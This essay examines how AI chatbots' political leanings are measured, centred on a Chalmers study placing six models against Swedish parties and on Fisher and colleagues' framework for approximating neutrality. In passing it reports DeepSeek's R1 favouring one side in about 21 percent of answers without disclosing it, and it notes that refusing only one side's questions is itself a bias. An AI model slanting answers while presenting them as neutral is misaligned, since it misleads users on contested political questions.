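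Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that the models usually placed themselves in the middle of Swedish politics and that only Grok stood out significantly. A Swedish news article about the study (Karlgren 2026, *Forskare*) went further and called the chatbots Centre Party supporters in its headline, but the study found no clear preference for any party.

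Grok is in the middle too, by the study's measure of distance from the parties. Its distances from the Social Democrats and the Moderates, who lead the two blocs, differ by only about 0.002 points. On average, Grok is 0.14 points closer to the four right-wing parties behind the outgoing government than to the Social Democrats, Greens and Left Party. DeepSeek is 0.13 points closer to those three left-wing parties, so it is about as far from an even balance as Grok.

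Grok stands out mainly in comparison with the other models, and on particular subjects. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. This difference is real and politically important, but comparing models with each other cannot show which of them is neutral, because a leaning that most of them share would look like the middle.

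A model can also appear in the middle of the party spectrum by taking no position. The study's party data come from voting advice applications, which record each party's answers as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never as 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0, which is 1 point from a party whose answers were always mild and 2 points from one whose answers were always strong, regardless of the party's politics. For a party with equal numbers of mild and strong answers, the distance would be 1.5. The six models' distances from the Social Democrats, the nearest party to all of them, range from 1.45 to 1.52.

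A model that argues for whatever the prompt proposes can also end up near the middle, much as the voter that always said "for" did in the invented parliament with four motions. The study's example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already requests one side. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the study treats these proposals as politically opposed.

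The prompts that openly asked for one side are better evidence of even-handedness. When asked to argue for a proposal, the models did so in 83 to 93 percent of texts, depending on the model, and when asked to argue against one, they did so in 97 to 99 percent. Refusals made up less than 1 percent of all texts, so the models would argue either side of almost any proposal. The published figures don't show whether they cooperated equally well with left-wing and right-wing requests. The researchers could find out by regrouping the same texts according to which parties support each proposal. The researchers had also not finished checking the automatic labels against human judgement.

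Results differ on other tasks, even for the same model. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a *Washington Post* investigation in which DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the six models in the Swedish study, gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of cases. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for.

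### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no choice of midpoint would make a model neutral. Moderate views are political views, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the effects of an answer. A model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular conversation, because its answers vary.

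They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. The table shows how each could be used to respond to a user who asks whether Sweden should adopt the euro.

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a bias |
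| Avoidance | The model gives related facts, such as which countries use the euro | A fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all the reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may gain credibility |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as such | The answer can still influence the user |
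| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same treatment | The shared answer may be slanted, and nobody gets a personal one |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | The user meets fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | Users need to know what the leanings are |

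The first four concern single answers, the next three concern a whole system, and the last concerns the whole market. Some of them conflict, since a model can't treat all users alike and also mirror each user's politics. None of the eight requires a model to stand at the midpoint between parties. Two models at 2 and 8 on the party scale would contribute to diversity, but two models at 5 would not, even though both pairs average 5.

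Fisher and colleagues also tested which approach models from 2024 and early 2025 took on 3,000 prompts about contested political questions. GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 percent of the time. About 21 percent of the answers from DeepSeek's R1 favoured one side without disclosing it. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels matched human checks only 75 percent of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain.

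The test also included statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several views 69 percent of the time. Whether that counts as balance or evasion depends on whether one considers the question settled. The researchers had to make that judgement themselves, and they describe their choices as subjective. A party spectrum is of only limited help here, because even when it shows that all the parties agree, they may agree on something false or unjust.

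### Describing a model and deciding where it should stand

Much of the trouble comes from using one number both to describe a model and to judge whether it is neutral. "On these 97 proposals, Claude's texts were closer to the Social Democrats than to the Moderates" is a description. To check it, a researcher needs sound data and a large enough difference, but not agreement on where neutral is. The Swedish study did not find a large enough difference. In the invented parliament, the model at 5 stays halfway between the centre-left and centre-right parties however many seats the new party wins.

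The claim that a model should be equally close to both parties is normative, so voting data cannot establish it. It needs an argument about what people are owed when they ask a machine political questions. Groseclose and Milyo's work contains both descriptive and normative claims. Their finding that the *New York Times* cited think tanks much as Lieberman did does not depend on the centre they chose, but their finding of liberal bias does.

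The party spectrum is useful for describing a model's leanings because people know what the parties stand for. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate labels for different countries and languages. Distances from named parties would fit well on such a label, especially if they were reported for each issue. Swedish readers would learn a lot from Grok's scores on migration and gender but little from its overall distances.

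Using the party middle as a target would have odd consequences. A company would have to adjust its models after elections, and differently in each country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* contrasts its results with a similar American study in which all the models leaned towards the Democrats, and suggests that Sweden's more left-leaning politics may help explain the difference. If so, moving a model to the American middle could push it to the right in Sweden. Parties would also gain influence over what chatbots tell people. If the middle were a plain mean of the parties' positions, a new extreme party would shift every model in the country by winning one seat.

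The middle may still be a sensible rule for particular jobs. A parliament that used a model to summarise its debates could decide to give each party space in proportion to its seats. Its members would be making a political choice about fairness, which they could defend to voters or change. A company that trains a chatbot towards the party middle is also making a political choice, and it should give its reasons instead of presenting the result as a measurement.
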